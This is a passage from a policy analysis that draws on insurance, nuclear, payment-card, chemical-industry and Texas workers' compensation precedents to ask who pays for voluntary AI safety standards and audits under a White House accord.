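The voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance backed by the certificate, in February 2026. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says the test results allowed insurers to cover what ElevenLabs' voice agents do for its customers. An insured product is easier to sell, so ElevenLabs may recover some of its costs. A competitor that wants the same cover will have to pass the tests too, which would be cost matching. The announcement doesn't give the premium,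 so it can't show whether better test results lower the price.

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points to a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, certifies them and sells the insurance, and the company seeking the certificate chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has good reason to be strict because it would lose money on claims against agents it certified. That incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself bears.

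The standard mainly addresses problems that worry business customers, such as false answers, leaked data and unauthorised actions. A developer could pass with a reliable customer-service agent and still have no plan for a model that can help make biological weapons.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can prevent enough harm to outweigh this effect only if something already makes companies too careless and the insurer can counteract it, for example by inspecting them, charging them according to their risk or refusing to cover them. Trout works for AIUC, though he says it didn't fund the research.

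A company may be careless because it couldn't pay for a disaster anyway. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. Anthropic is worth over ten times that, so it could pay on paper, but its share price would probably collapse after such an accident. Trout's condition clearly holds for small developers and for the worst disasters. It is less certain to hold for a large developer facing a $100 billion accident.

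Trout also thinks developers spend too little on safety because they are racing for market share, because rivals can use their research, and because one company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. The earlier evidence supports each of these reasons to some degree. An insurer that covered every developer could pay for safety research once and benefit from fewer claims across all of them.

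He suspects founders of young companies are overconfident as well, which is harder to check. Anthropic doesn't sound overconfident in its 93 pages of risks, but a company can describe a danger at length and still underestimate it.

Insurers struggle most to measure safety. Catastrophes are rare, so insurers have no record of claims from which to calculate a premium. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that standard tests of AI models fall short of what insurers need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. Models also change quickly. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* says some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so a one-year policy on a named model could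 be out of date well before it expired.

Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), to cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Critics have found that insurers in other markets underprice risk to win business from competitors, which a single insurer wouldn't have to do. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law makes developers buy the cover.

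He would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. A captive pays claims with its owner's money, so no outsider has a financial reason to check the owner's safeguards. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had discussed setting one up. The mutual also has a drawback, because the leading developers would own the company that decides whether a newcomer gets compulsory insurance.

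### Nuclear operators who pay for each other's accidents

The American nuclear power industry has a system close to Trout's. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to buy private liability insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion in coverage.

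The US nuclear insurance pool spreads the cost of accidents across reactor operators but does little to reward safety. An operator owes the same amount per reactor whatever its safety record, and no accident has yet been expensive enough to trigger the contributions. Private insurers paid the claims after Three Mile Island, which came to about $71 million. An operator also pays at most about $25 million per reactor in any year, which would be about 8 per cent of revenue for a reactor that earns $300 million a year.

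The Act limits what the operators owe in total, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything more. The Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, several times the American limit.

The mutual insurer Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of long shutdowns, and it can charge all members extra premiums after a large loss. NEIL has required members to belong to the industry's peer-review body and has used that body's safety ratings in setting premiums. A careful operator can therefore recover some of its safety costs by paying lower premiums than a careless one.

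NEIL had several advantages that an AI mutual would lack. When it began in 1980, most American electricity companies were local monopolies that could share safety information without losing sales to each other, and their regulators let them charge customers for reasonable costs. Their reactors were similar and changed slowly. A federal regulator also inspected every plant, so NEIL's premiums aren't the only reason reactors became safer. And NEIL insures its members' own property, which they would want to protect anyway, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the mutual.

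### Sharing the bill among AI developers

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes something like Price-Anderson's second layer for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, each owing a share based on its own riskiness. Friedman argues that this would give developers a reason to monitor each other, share safety tools and agree on common audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary.

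Suppose Alder causes damage of 1,000 and can pay only 400, so Birch and Cedar must cover the remaining 600. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Unless the formula also counts safeguards, Birch and Cedar would each pay 300 if they are the same size, even if Cedar has audited controls and Birch has none.

Friedman expects developers to insure each other against these bills, and suggests that such a mutual could offer more cover to members with better safeguards and charge riskier members more. Cedar could then get some credit for its safeguards, and Birch would have to improve its controls to match or pay more. Voluntary pledges have mostly failed to produce such matching.

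Moral hazard is an obvious objection, because Alder might take more risks if its rivals would pay for the damage. Friedman's simplest answer is to make Alder spend everything it has before the others owe anything. He admits that this could destroy a developer that was about to make an important safety advance, so he also considers a fixed threshold, with the others' payments treated as loans.

A harder problem is that Cedar might see Birch taking risks and be unable to stop it. If Birch then had an accident, Cedar would face a bill for it on top of its own safety spending. The plan also depends on courts holding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely do, developers have little reason to worry about a rival's accident.

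### What cyber insurers did about weak security

Insurance against hacking is a closer comparison than nuclear power, because software changes quickly and insurers started with little data. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and three colleagues collected over 100 policies from American insurers, along with the questionnaires that applicants filled in and the formulas behind the premiums. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price on the applicant's revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas took account of particular security controls. So an insurer might ask many questions about security and still charge a careful company much the same as a careless one.

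Insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Marsh found that American cyber premiums were 130 per cent higher in late 2021 than a year before. Many insurers also began refusing to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Riedenstein credits insurers with making this control standard. They probably helped, but companies also feared the attacks, and regulators were demanding the control too.

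Insurers matched costs more clearly by refusing cover than they rewarded good security through premiums. A company that already used multi-factor authentication could still face a much higher premium because the whole market was paying for the attacks, but it did keep its insurance.

Some companies have given insurers false answers. In 2022 Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, for overstating its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two agreed to cancel the policy. AI developers could face similar disputes. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the interviewer tells the insurance lawyer David Halbreich that underwriters now ask for model cards (documents describing a model and its tests) and evaluation results. An insurer may later use what a developer submits to deny a claim.

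The White House accord could create the same risk. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally under the accord. He presented this as a way to enforce the accord. But it might also discourage staff from writing problems down, and an insurer would have less evidence to use against a non-adopter with no such reports.

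### What business customers ask of suppliers

Business customers have already made AI developers match one another on copyright. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic each promised business customers indemnities, or protection, against some copyright claims over their AI's output. No law required this, but once one supplier had offered to pay, it was awkward for the others to refuse. Microsoft required a safeguard in return, covering only customers who kept its content filters switched on.

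These indemnities spread quickly because customers feared being sued. A bank has much less to fear from a stranger using the same model to make a weapon, so few customers have a reason to demand an indemnity for that, and developers have little reason to offer one.

Large companies also send suppliers questionnaires before they buy. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published one for AI in 2025, and the financial industry's information-sharing group FS-ISAC has a guide to assessing suppliers of generative AI. Common questionnaires save a developer from answering the same questions in a different form for every customer. They also make it harder for Birch to win business if it has no safety work to report.

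Buyers can use a questionnaire to request a document without improving safety much. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies from suppliers of large language models. The requirement applies equally to every supplier, but its aim was to prevent political bias in the models.

### Who paid for payment-card security

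Payment cards are the clearest precedent for a security standard imposed through contracts. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks agreed on common rules for protecting customers' card details. The networks put the rules into their contracts with banks, which put them into their contracts with shops. A shop that refused could lose the ability to take cards. The largest shops had to pay an outside assessor every year, while smaller ones could usually fill in a questionnaire about their own security.

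Merchants were slow to comply with the standard until December 2006, when Visa offered banks $20 million in rewards if their largest merchants complied and threatened fines of up to $25,000 a month for each one that didn't. By the end of 2007, more than three-quarters of the largest American merchants had shown that they met the standard.

Retailers paid most of the cost. Their lobby group, the National Retail Federation, put their spending at more than $1 billion within a few years, about 50 times what Visa had offered in rewards. The group had a reason to choose a high figure, but the card networks had clearly passed on most of the cost. Shoppers probably paid part of it too, because competing retailers, like the three developers in the Cournot example, can raise prices more easily when they all face the same cost.

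A shop that met the standard could still have to pay when card details were stolen. Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and within three months hackers had stolen details of about 40 million cards. Target later agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards.

After hackers stole card details from the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's, its bank passed on about $1.9 million in charges from Mastercard. A federal court ruled in 2016 that the chain's cyber policy didn't cover the charges because the chain had accepted that liability in a contract. A developer that promises safeguards to a customer could likewise find that its insurance doesn't cover liability arising from that promise.

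In AI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft come closest to the card networks' position, because many businesses buy models through their cloud services. They could refuse to sell a model whose developer had no outside audit. But a developer can also sell directly to customers, whereas a shop can't accept Visa cards without Visa. The three companies also make their own models, so they could use such a rule to raise their competitors' costs.

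## Voluntary safety and environmental standards in other industries

Card networks got retailers to pay for security because few shops can afford to refuse cards. Most voluntary safety programmes lack such a strong incentive. But some have run for decades, and researchers have compared their members with other companies over ten years or more, which nobody can yet do for AI.

These studies mostly measure pollution and accidents rather than spending, so they give only indirect evidence of who paid. If members of a programme cut pollution no faster than other companies, they probably spent little extra on it, and people living near their plants bore the harm instead.

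### How Responsible Care worked

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Except near the plants, people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little alone to protect its reputation.

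The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning, pollution and workers' safety. The codes set no limits on plants' emissions. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices.

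Each company in Responsible Care assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association said it would expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that it had never done so. One of the association's directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason, because it often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. Unlike the White House accord, Responsible Care did not require an outside auditor until 2005.

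### What members did compared with other chemical companies

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used a federal database in which plants report their releases of toxic chemicals, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry branch, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions differed from the prediction.

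Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants. Companies were more likely to join if they were large, well known or focused on chemicals, as one would expect of firms with a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also more likely to join if they polluted more than similar companies.

Members' scores then improved more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 points a year. That gap is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2.

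King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies outside it. In that case, part of the burden fell on companies that had made no commitments. But members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, or had fewer cheap improvements left to make. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that removes lasting differences between companies, the gap in scores was no longer statistically significant. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and only weak evidence that it slowed it down.

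A company can get the benefit of a programme like this without doing the work. Suppose membership is worth $6 million a year in goodwill to each member. Alder spends $5 million a year improving its plants, Birch spends $500,000 on meetings and forms, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Alder gains $1 million and Birch gains $5.5 million. If an accident at Birch then cuts the value of membership to $4 million, Alder loses $1 million a year by belonging, while Birch still gains $3.5 million. Alder now has a reason to cut its spending or leave, and companies like Birch still have a strong reason to join.

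Companies can also benefit from staying out of a trade association. Nash observes that non-members can enjoy many of its collective benefits, such as its lobbying. They can also benefit from the share-price protection that Barnett and King found.

### Separating the programme's effect from who joined

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than similar companies before the programme could have changed anything. Simply comparing members with non-members would therefore make the programme look worse than it was. Selection can also make a useless programme look effective, if the companies that join were going to clean up anyway.

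Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a later study, compared 2,735 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. In an ordinary regression, members' plants emitted about 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants. After the economists corrected for which companies chose to join, the difference was 3 to 5 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. So roughly 15 to 17 of the 20 percentage points probably came from the kind of company that joined.

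The correction relies on companies joining as a whole, while each plant has its own pollution. Suppose Dow Chemical joins Responsible Care partly because it faces strong local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. Its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. The economists used membership that came about in this way to estimate its effect on a plant's pollution. The method assumes that an improvement in New Jersey doesn't make the same improvement cheaper in Louisiana. That assumption is somewhat doubtful because the programme is meant to spread good practice, although their statistical tests didn't reject it.

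The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers more plants and reports a worse result. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset about four years of decline. The two versions differ on whether membership raised pollution at all, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Neither found that membership lowered pollution on average.

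Dawson and Segerson's theory predicted that a few companies would do the work of a voluntary programme while the rest free-rode. In an early version of their paper on Responsible Care, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found little evidence of such a group. The programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1 per cent of member plants, and big plants did no better than small ones. Few members may therefore have borne any cost for reducing pollution, because so few did anything extra.

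The record on accidents is much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched each member's plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

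A plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution is to the neighbours. Members may therefore have followed the parts of the programme that paid for themselves.

### What changed when outside auditors arrived

The association announced in 2002 that it would require independent certification. The rule took effect in 2005. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. Quality Digest reports that members argued intensely over the change. Progress had levelled off in some areas by then, and few people outside the industry recognised or supported the programme.

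Government rules also came to cover more of the programme's activities, rising from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent in 2002, according to Vidovic and her co-authors' 2013 draft. This is the clearest sign of cost matching in the chemical industry, because companies outside the association had to follow those rules too. By 2002, a company that had adopted the codes early was at a disadvantage only on the remaining quarter. Responsible Care may have had little to do with this increase, since Bhopal had alarmed legislators as well as chemical companies.

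Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared the change in pollution at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period, and found that certification made no measurable difference. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach for accidents and also found no significant effect.

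| Study | Sample | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Membership and pollution | Members improved slightly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership and pollution, corrected for selection | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership and accidents, corrected for selection | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
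| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Outside certification and pollution | No clear effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Outside certification and accidents | No clear effect |

The auditors' task may explain the disappointing result. They checked that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard set no limits on pollution. The White House accord's auditors could end up doing something similar if each developer decides what its own controls should achieve.

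Andrew King is more positive about the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The certification studies don't support so strong a claim. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell whether the programme contributed to that fall.

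Audits cost money, and small companies seem to have minded the expense most. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA) had about 300 members, and the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than three-quarters of them had fewer than 500 employees. After licensing Responsible Care for 15 years, SOCMA replaced it in 2005 with its own programme, ChemStewards, which it considered better suited to smaller companies, according to PharmTech's *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program*.

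ChemStewards still required outside checks, but it had several tiers and gave companies in the lower two until the end of 2008 to complete their first on-site verification, according to Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move*. The programme has not become mere paperwork since then, at least by SOCMA's own account. Its *ChemStewards White Paper 2026* (2026) still lists outside verification as part of the programme's foundation.

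The larger association also shrank. King and Lenox put it at about 180 companies around the end of the 1990s, and EPA (2007) counted 130, which still made about 85 per cent of American chemicals by volume. Some companies may have left to avoid the audits, but mergers would have reduced the number too.

### Lighter inspections for members, heavier ones for the rest

Members did get some relief from government inspections. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) finds that they had fewer planned inspections by the federal workplace-safety inspectorate than non-members. Planned inspections are the useful ones to study because accidents or complaints trigger the other kinds. The reduction was too small to change a plant's overall chance of being inspected.

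A careful company deserves fewer inspections, and inspecting it less often gives inspectors more time for other companies. But if inspectors go by membership rather than performance, a company like Birch gets the same reduction just for filling in its forms.

*Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) reports that in Mexico's Clean Industry programme, the plants most likely to seek certification were those that could comply cheaply. The authorities apparently treated a missing certificate as a warning sign, and the programme led to more inspections and better-targeted ones. Uncertified plants that broke the rules would then be more likely to get caught, so they would bear a cost for staying out, as adopters do for complying. This works only if certified plants are cleaner than the others. In the early years of Responsible Care, heavy polluters were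 more likely to join, so inspectors who targeted plants that had not joined would have gone to the wrong ones.

### ISO 14001 and suppliers

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, first published in 1996 and open to companies in any industry. An outside auditor certifies that a factory has identified its effects on the environment, set goals and put someone in charge of meeting them. The standard sets no limit on emissions, and neither does the Responsible Care audit, which is partly based on it.

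The evidence on whether certification works is mixed but better than for Responsible Care. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. In a research review, Vidovic and colleagues call work by Potoski and Prakash and by Michael Toffel the most systematic, and both found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others did. Andrew King and his co-authors found no link between certification and lower emissions. Michael Russo found that emissions fell the longer a facility had been certified.

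Some of the most favourable early results came from questionnaires. One survey covered only certified companies, so it had no comparison group. In two others, the managers who answered questions about the standard's benefits were probably the ones who had decided to adopt it.

Customers helped ISO 14001 spread. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified. General Motors set a deadline of the end of 2002, and Ford wanted every factory that supplied it certified by mid-2003. A parts maker that had ignored the standard now had to get certified as its competitors had, or risk losing two of the largest accounts in the industry.

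Export markets had a similar effect. In *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), Prakash and Potoski looked at 108 countries over seven years and found that more companies in a country adopted ISO 14001 when companies in its main export markets had already done so. National counts can't show which customers asked which suppliers for certificates, but the pattern fits what Ford and General Motors did.

A limited search found no study of whether the car makers paid more for parts from certified factories, so this account of who bore the expense is partly inference. The main expenses of certification are staff time and an auditor's fee, and neither rises much with the number of parts a factory makes. In the Cournot example, a lump-sum cost of that kind doesn't raise the price in the short run, even when every seller faces it. Ford and General Motors were also known for pressing their suppliers to cut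 prices. Suppliers therefore probably absorbed most of the expense at first. Prices could have risen later if some suppliers left the market, and a factory that reduced its energy use or waste would have recovered part of the expense.

The common standard did save suppliers some duplication, since a single certificate satisfied both car makers. Chemical companies wanted the same benefit, and their association, the American Chemistry Council, created a combined certificate so that members didn't need separate audits for Responsible Care and ISO 14001. The council has also extended Responsible Care to the supply chain, and says that the transport and distribution companies it accepts as partners take on the same commitments as manufacturers.

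### How nuclear operators keep watch on each other

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident would destroy the whole industry. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and pays dues. The dues fund inspections of all the plants, so a well-run company helps pay for finding faults at a badly run one. Each owner still pays for its own repairs. In the early decades, most could pass that cost on to their customers.

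About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including specialists on loan from other companies, who take what they learn back to their employers. INPO doesn't publish the grade it gives each plant, but it tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face peers whose businesses that plant is endangering. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

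When embarrassment fails to move a plant's managers, INPO can go to the company's directors or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years. Early in 1988 it sent the owner's directors a damning assessment of the company's management, and the chairman and president soon left. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, write that INPO had twice passed its findings to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

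Rees judged INPO highly successful, and the industry's record did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because the NRC had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators were gaining experience. All the operators had joined INPO at about the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that programmes in concentrated industries often have this problem. Researchers can compare members and non-members of Responsible Care only because so many companies stayed out.

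King and Lenox list several ways in which the nuclear industry differed from the chemical industry. It had far fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and INPO had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator could lose its plant for ignoring INPO, and didn't lose customers to less careful competitors by following it.

Low competition may have mattered less than the other two conditions. Around 2000, electricity companies sold about half of America's reactors to businesses whose prices the state no longer set. Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) and found that safety improved after the sales, although critics had expected the new owners to skimp on it. A reactor in a competitive market earns nothing while it is shut, so its owner has a strong reason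 to avoid problems that could shut it down. But INPO and the NRC kept inspecting every plant, so Hausman's result can't show how competition would affect safety without those inspections.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI developers

Less careful companies also bore the costs of voluntary standards where an outsider could seriously harm them and all their competitors had to deal with that outsider too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a reactor, and Ford could drop a supplier. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no such outsider until the law came to require what its codes did, and its label benefited careless members about as much as careful ones.

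| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | ISO 14001 at car suppliers | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with the power to punish | None within the programme | The customer | The regulator | None under the accord |
| Who checks | The company itself | Paid outside auditor | Inspectors and staff from other operators | Outside auditors, under the accord |
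| Who takes part | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Suppliers to the two car makers | Every operator | Six signatories |
| Competition between participants | Strong | Strong | Weak at first | Strong |

AI developers resemble nuclear operators mainly in number. There are only a few leading developers, and each would suffer if another caused a disaster. But every nuclear operator joined INPO, whereas several large AI developers haven't signed the accord.

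The biggest difference is that no American agency can inspect every frontier developer and shut down an unsafe model the way the NRC can shut down a reactor. The laws in California and New York hold developers only to frameworks they write themselves, which is close to how Responsible Care worked before 2005. A very large customer could take the regulator's place, as Ford did for its suppliers. So far, the largest customer to use its power over AI safeguards has been the Pentagon, which wanted fewer safeguards.

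Competition makes mutual inspection harder for AI developers than it was for the early nuclear operators, since Anthropic is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers study its unreleased models. Independent evaluators such as METR could do part of the job of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but they would need permission to tell each chief executive how their company's safeguards compare with the other's, and a regulator to report to if companies ignored their findings.

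The accord comes closest to meeting the condition of an outside audit, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that an audit won't be enough by itself. INPO's teams judged how well people ran a plant, whereas the chemical auditors checked that a management system existed. An auditor who attacks a developer's safeguards and counts how often they fail would be working more like INPO's teams.

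Researchers could judge Responsible Care because every large chemical plant, whether or not its owner was a member, had to report its toxic releases to the government each year. King and Lenox say such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record, though outsiders could build a small one by repeating the same refusal tests on every developer's models each year. They would need to start before the accord's minimum standards fall due on 31 January 2027. If they start later and find that the signatories' models are safer than the rest, they won't know whether the signatories' models were already safer before that date.

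## Firms that opt out of a rule, and AI rules that firms may opt into

Researchers who studied Responsible Care had data on how much non-members polluted, but not on how much money they saved by staying out. Texas has better records of savings. It is the only US state that lets almost any private employer leave the workers' compensation system, and some large companies that left have shared their injury records with researchers.

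### What Texas employers give up by leaving

Outside Texas, nearly every US employer has to insure its staff against injuries at work. An injured worker gets medical care and part of any lost wages, whoever was at fault, and in return can't sue the employer for negligence. Texas employers can opt out, so those that stay in the system pay a cost they could avoid in exchange for protection from these lawsuits.

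An employer that leaves loses this protection. If a worker sues, the employer can't argue that the worker was partly to blame, had accepted the risk or got hurt because of a colleague's mistake. The worker still has to prove negligence, and a ruling by the state's highest court in April 2025 slightly reduced the legal risk of leaving. These employers may now be able to shift some or all of the fault to somebody else, according to Fisher Phillips' *Texas Supreme Court Lets Employers Shift Fault To Third Parties* (2025). The Texas Department of Insurance's *Snapshot* (2024) reports that 24 per cent of private employers, with 13 per cent of employees in the state, were outside the system in 2024.

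Most large employers that leave the Texas workers' compensation system set up their own injury plans. *Rejecting the Grand Bargain* (Morantz, 2016) compares 15 of these plans with the state system. The private plans pay lost wages from the first day instead of after a week, and most replace a larger share of them, though workers pay tax on the money. In other ways they are much stricter. The company limits the choice of doctor, pays nothing for permanent partial disabilities and can refuse a claim if the worker didn't report the injury by the end of the shift or within 24 hours. Texas law doesn't protect these workers from dismissal for reporting an injury, and most of the plans send negligence claims to arbitration.

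### How much large companies saved

In an earlier telephone survey, reported in *Opting Out of Workers' Compensation in Texas* (Morantz, 2010), virtually all the large companies said that opting out had saved them money. Managers may not be the best judges of their own decision, so for the 2016 study Morantz used claims records from 15 companies between 1998 and 2010.

Each company also had sites in other states, where it had to stay in the compensation system. Suppose that after a company left the system in Texas, injury costs per hour worked fell by 6 cents at its Texas stores and by 1 cent at its other stores. The estimated saving from leaving would be 5 cents, because the company would probably have saved the other cent anyway.

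Morantz's preferred estimate is that injury costs fell by 44 per cent, from about 14 to 8 cents per hour worked. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, the cost drops from $280 to $160. *Opting out of Workers' Compensation* (Jinks, Kniesner and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method on 25 companies that left between 2004 and 2016 and found almost the same overall saving.

| | Morantz, 15 companies | Jinks and colleagues, 25 companies |
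|---|---|---|
| Total injury costs | 44% lower | 46% lower |
| Medical costs | 28% lower | 41–46% lower |
| Payments for lost wages | 74% lower | 70% lower |
| Severe injuries that are hard to fake | 47% fewer | No clear change |
| Denied claims | Not reported | About 165% more |

The reason costs fell so much is less clear. Morantz recalculated the state system's costs without four things that the private plans typically exclude or limit: permanent partial disabilities, chiropractic care, certain illnesses and strains, and payments above a cap. The private plans were still more than 35 per cent cheaper, so these four differences explain at most about a fifth of the saving. Many of the companies credited the 24-hour deadline and their control over doctors, but she couldn't test either explanation with her data.

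The companies may also have become safer, since a negligent employer outside the system can face a large lawsuit. Morantz found a 47 per cent fall in severe injuries, which fits this explanation but would also fit companies rejecting more claims or dismissing workers who reported injuries. Jinks and colleagues found no clear fall in a similar group of injuries. They did find that workers lost about 80 per cent fewer days of work, which could mean better treatment or pressure to come back too early.

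Leaving also had costs. In the second study, the average lump-sum settlement rose from $3 to $375 per claim. Jinks and colleagues suggest that the risk of a large settlement and the expense of running a separate plan for one state may explain why more companies don't leave.

### Costs that moved to somebody else

The saving appears in the employer's injury accounts, but neither study could track what happened after a claim was rejected. If a worker with a $5,000 back injury misses the 24-hour deadline, the company's injury plan saves $5,000. The worker might then pay for treatment personally, use the company's ordinary health insurance or turn to a public programme such as Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. If the health insurer pays, part of the cost may return to the same employer through higher premiums.

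Jinks and colleagues think a large shift to health insurance is unlikely, because workers would have to pay part of the bill, but they can't rule it out. The UT News commentary *Texas Must Stop Eroding Workers Compensation Laws* (2016) argues that injury costs move to workers, their families and taxpayers. That is plausible, particularly for permanent disabilities, but no one has measured how much of the cost moves. Morantz lists this among the most important questions for further research.

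Many smaller employers, by contrast, offer no plan at all. Insurance Journal's *Percentage of Texas Workers’ Comp System Non-Subscribers Declines* (2017) reports the state's estimate that about 414,000 workers, or 4 per cent of private-sector employees, had no cover for injuries at work. They can still sue, but a worker who can't prove negligence bears the whole loss.

Both studies reduce the selection problem by comparing each company with itself. Comparing employers inside the system with those outside it would mislead, because earlier data show that those outside tend to be smaller and, in some industries, safer. But the results still come from companies that chose to leave, presumably because they expected to save money. An employer with more dangerous work or a worse record in court might save nothing. Some employers that stayed hadn't really made a choice. In a 2014 survey by the Texas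 Department of Insurance, 22 per cent of those in the system said they had bought cover mainly because they thought the law required it.

Employers that stay in the system would pay more for insurance if the safest employers left, because those remaining would have a higher average accident rate. Jinks and colleagues cite research by Cabral, Cui and Dworsky that found no evidence of this in Texas. Insurance rates there have also fallen by 81 per cent since 2003. So the savings of employers that opted out probably came from their own workers, insurers and doctors, or from fewer accidents, rather than from the employers that stayed.

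### What investors did when companies could choose

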